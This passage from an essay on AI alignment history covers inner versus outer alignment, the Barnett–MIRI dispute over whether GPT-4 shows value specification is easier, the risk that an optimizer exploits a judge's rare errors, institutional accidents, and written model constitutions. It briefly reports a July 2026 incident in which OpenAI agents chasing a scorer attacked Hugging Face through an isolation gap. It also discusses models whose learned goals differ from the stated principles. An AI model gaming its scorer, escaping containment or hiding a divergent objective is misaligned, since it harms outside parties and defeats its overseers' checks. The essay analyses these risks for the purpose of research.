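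Concrete Problems comes closest to this case in its discussion of distributional shift, where the designer has chosen the right objective and the system would behave correctly if it had "perfect beliefs". This covers a robot that uses a factory cleaner on an office carpet because it doesn't know the cleaner is unsuitable there, but not the agent that seeks red things. That agent can know exactly where the door is and still not go there, and better beliefs would only help it find red objects.

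Soares and Fallenstein used the contraception example in their 2014 agenda only to show that understanding a goal doesn't make a system adopt it. The example also illustrates Hubinger and colleagues' point that selecting for one objective can produce a creature with a different one.

It is hard to blame the 2016 writers much for this omission. Hubinger and colleagues could point only to networks that planned by searching because researchers had built the search into them. They admit that the conditions under which training would produce such a network by itself were "very poorly understood", and that they assumed without proof that a network that searches will have a coherent objective. They offer evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that one optimizer can produce another. Later researchers have often spoken more loosely of goals represented inside a network,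 which doesn't require the network to run an explicit search.

### The dispute over language models

The distinction between the two kinds of alignment became central to an argument about whether MIRI had been wrong. Yudkowsky had written an essay in which a genie, asked to get someone's mother away from a burning building, throws her out of it. Readers took it to mean that a machine would have great trouble with human common sense. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that generally did what people meant.

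Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on LessWrong, argued that MIRI's writers should conclude that alignment was easier than they had thought. He stressed that he wasn't accusing them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. He distinguished three achievements:

- An AI understands human values. It may still lie about them or say nothing.
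- People have a function that they can consult to find out how good an outcome is. Barnett calls this value identification, or value specification.
- An AI cares about maximizing that function.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was well on the way to the second. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer, about as good as an average person's. He thought MIRI had clearly presented this as difficult. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

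MIRI's writers replied that Barnett had misread the argument. Yudkowsky answered under the post that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions was not enough. He said the complexity of human values matters because a complicated target is harder to get into the preferences. Soares had already said that most of the problem lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less in choosing where to point it. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made a partial concession, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at general science. He called this an update to some of their models.

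That concession seems important. In 2010, Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If machines could understand people only once they were nearly powerful enough to take over, that would be too late to help. One commenter explained the change similarly, saying that people had once expected that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, so they looked for alternatives such as corrigibility.

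The 2014 agenda supports part of each side's case. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it isn't enough for a system to work out the intended goals, because its makers must also build it to pursue them. This is what MIRI's writers said they had always meant. But Soares and Fallenstein also listed representing those goals, finding training data for them and modelling the operator as unsolved problems. They suggested that an intelligent system could work out that people care whether a human-shaped object is really human, and not whether there is a breeze. Language models can now make that kind of judgement, so Barnett is right that part of the old problem has become easier.

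His argument is weaker on the step from judging outcomes to optimizing them. He describes value identification in one place as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely", and in another as having one whose judgements fairly accurately match those of ordinary people. A function can meet the second standard without meeting the first. Suppose a language model misjudges one plan in 1,000, and another system uses its ratings to search through a million plans. That search will include about 1,000 misjudged plans. If one of them is terrible and has the highest rating, the system will choose it. Hibbard's smile recognizer would have failed in the same way. A more accurate judge makes such plans rarer but doesn't remove the incentive to find them.

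Barnett considered a stricter standard unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's essays, which used examples that any ordinary person could judge. The burning-building example does require only common sense, but MIRI's papers were consistently about machines that optimize much harder than people do, so the stricter standard was not new in 2023.

One participant in the wider discussion thought that if by 2029 someone builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms and lets its user shut it down, people should admit that a substantial part of the problem has been solved. Such a robot would satisfy much of what Amodei and colleagues asked for in 2016. Taylor and colleagues would also ask whether the same methods would work for a far more capable machine.

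### Accidents and institutions

Critics who study deployed systems object that the 2016 agendas concentrate too much on objectives. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real incidents and found that the vocabulary of *Concrete Problems* describes some of what went wrong. They argued, however, that a fuller explanation has to include the people and organisations around a system. On this view, a safety measure that works as designed can still fail once an institution uses it.

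In a conversation with Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Amodei discussed Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He explained this mainly as a problem of distributional shift. The training photographs of people were mostly of white people, so the software was processing faces unlike those in its training data and should have detected that its predictions were uncertain. Engineers can work on that problem, but it doesn't explain why Google had such a collection of photographs, who tested the product, or why the company released it. A system that reported low confidence on dark-skinned faces might avoid the insult and still work less well for dark-skinned people.

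Baum raised the question of who is liable when an AI system causes harm that its programmers didn't intend. A better objective function doesn't settle this. It seems harsh to punish the programmers as if they had caused the harm deliberately, but such systems are bound to fail in ways nobody predicts.

In their defence, Amodei and colleagues had listed fairness and policy as related problems and expected useful overlap with them. Amodei also told Baum that not every researcher has to work on social effects, as long as enough of the field does. This division of labour is a problem because the same accident often has both technical and organisational causes. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, which is a familiar problem with objectives. But OpenAI had also given them impossible tasks by mistake and left a gap in their isolation, and both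 were failures by the organisation that ran the test.

### Written values again

AI companies now regularly write down values for their models, though researchers before 2016 had concluded that people couldn't do this. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a list of principles in plain English. A language model uses the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers. It then uses them to choose between pairs of answers, and these choices replace some of the human judgments used to train a reward model. OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in May 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons behind its guidance and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight.

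Constitutions for language models don't directly contradict the older argument. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible to write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, which at the time meant code or mathematics. A constitution can be short and vague because the model has already learned from human text what words like "harm" and "honest" usually mean. The values are still mostly learned, and developers use the constitution to select among them.

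Bensinger once discussed instructing a young AI to become "friendly" when it was clever enough to understand the term. He objected that someone would have to code the instruction, and that there would be "no ghost in the machine" to know what it meant. Language models have greatly weakened that objection. Soares raised a different objection in his 2017 talk. He considered precision a virtue in safety-critical software and warned against instructions vague enough to cover a large part of human ethics. His objection still applies, because two careful readers can disagree about what a constitution requires in a hard case.

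Training on a written document also leaves the problem of inner alignment unsolved. A model may follow the constitution in every situation its developers test because it has adopted the principles, or because it has learned something else that agrees with them in those situations, and the developers can't tell which by reading the document. A public constitution does let people outside the company compare the model's behaviour with what the developers said they intended, which they can't easily do with a reward model.

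A written document also shows whose wishes count. A company's staff usually write it, for a system that millions of people use. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and trained a model on the result. This gave more people a say, but the organisers still decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into a text. Soares and Fallenstein's worry about operators who hold too much power applies here too, since whoever can edit the document can change what the system learns to value.
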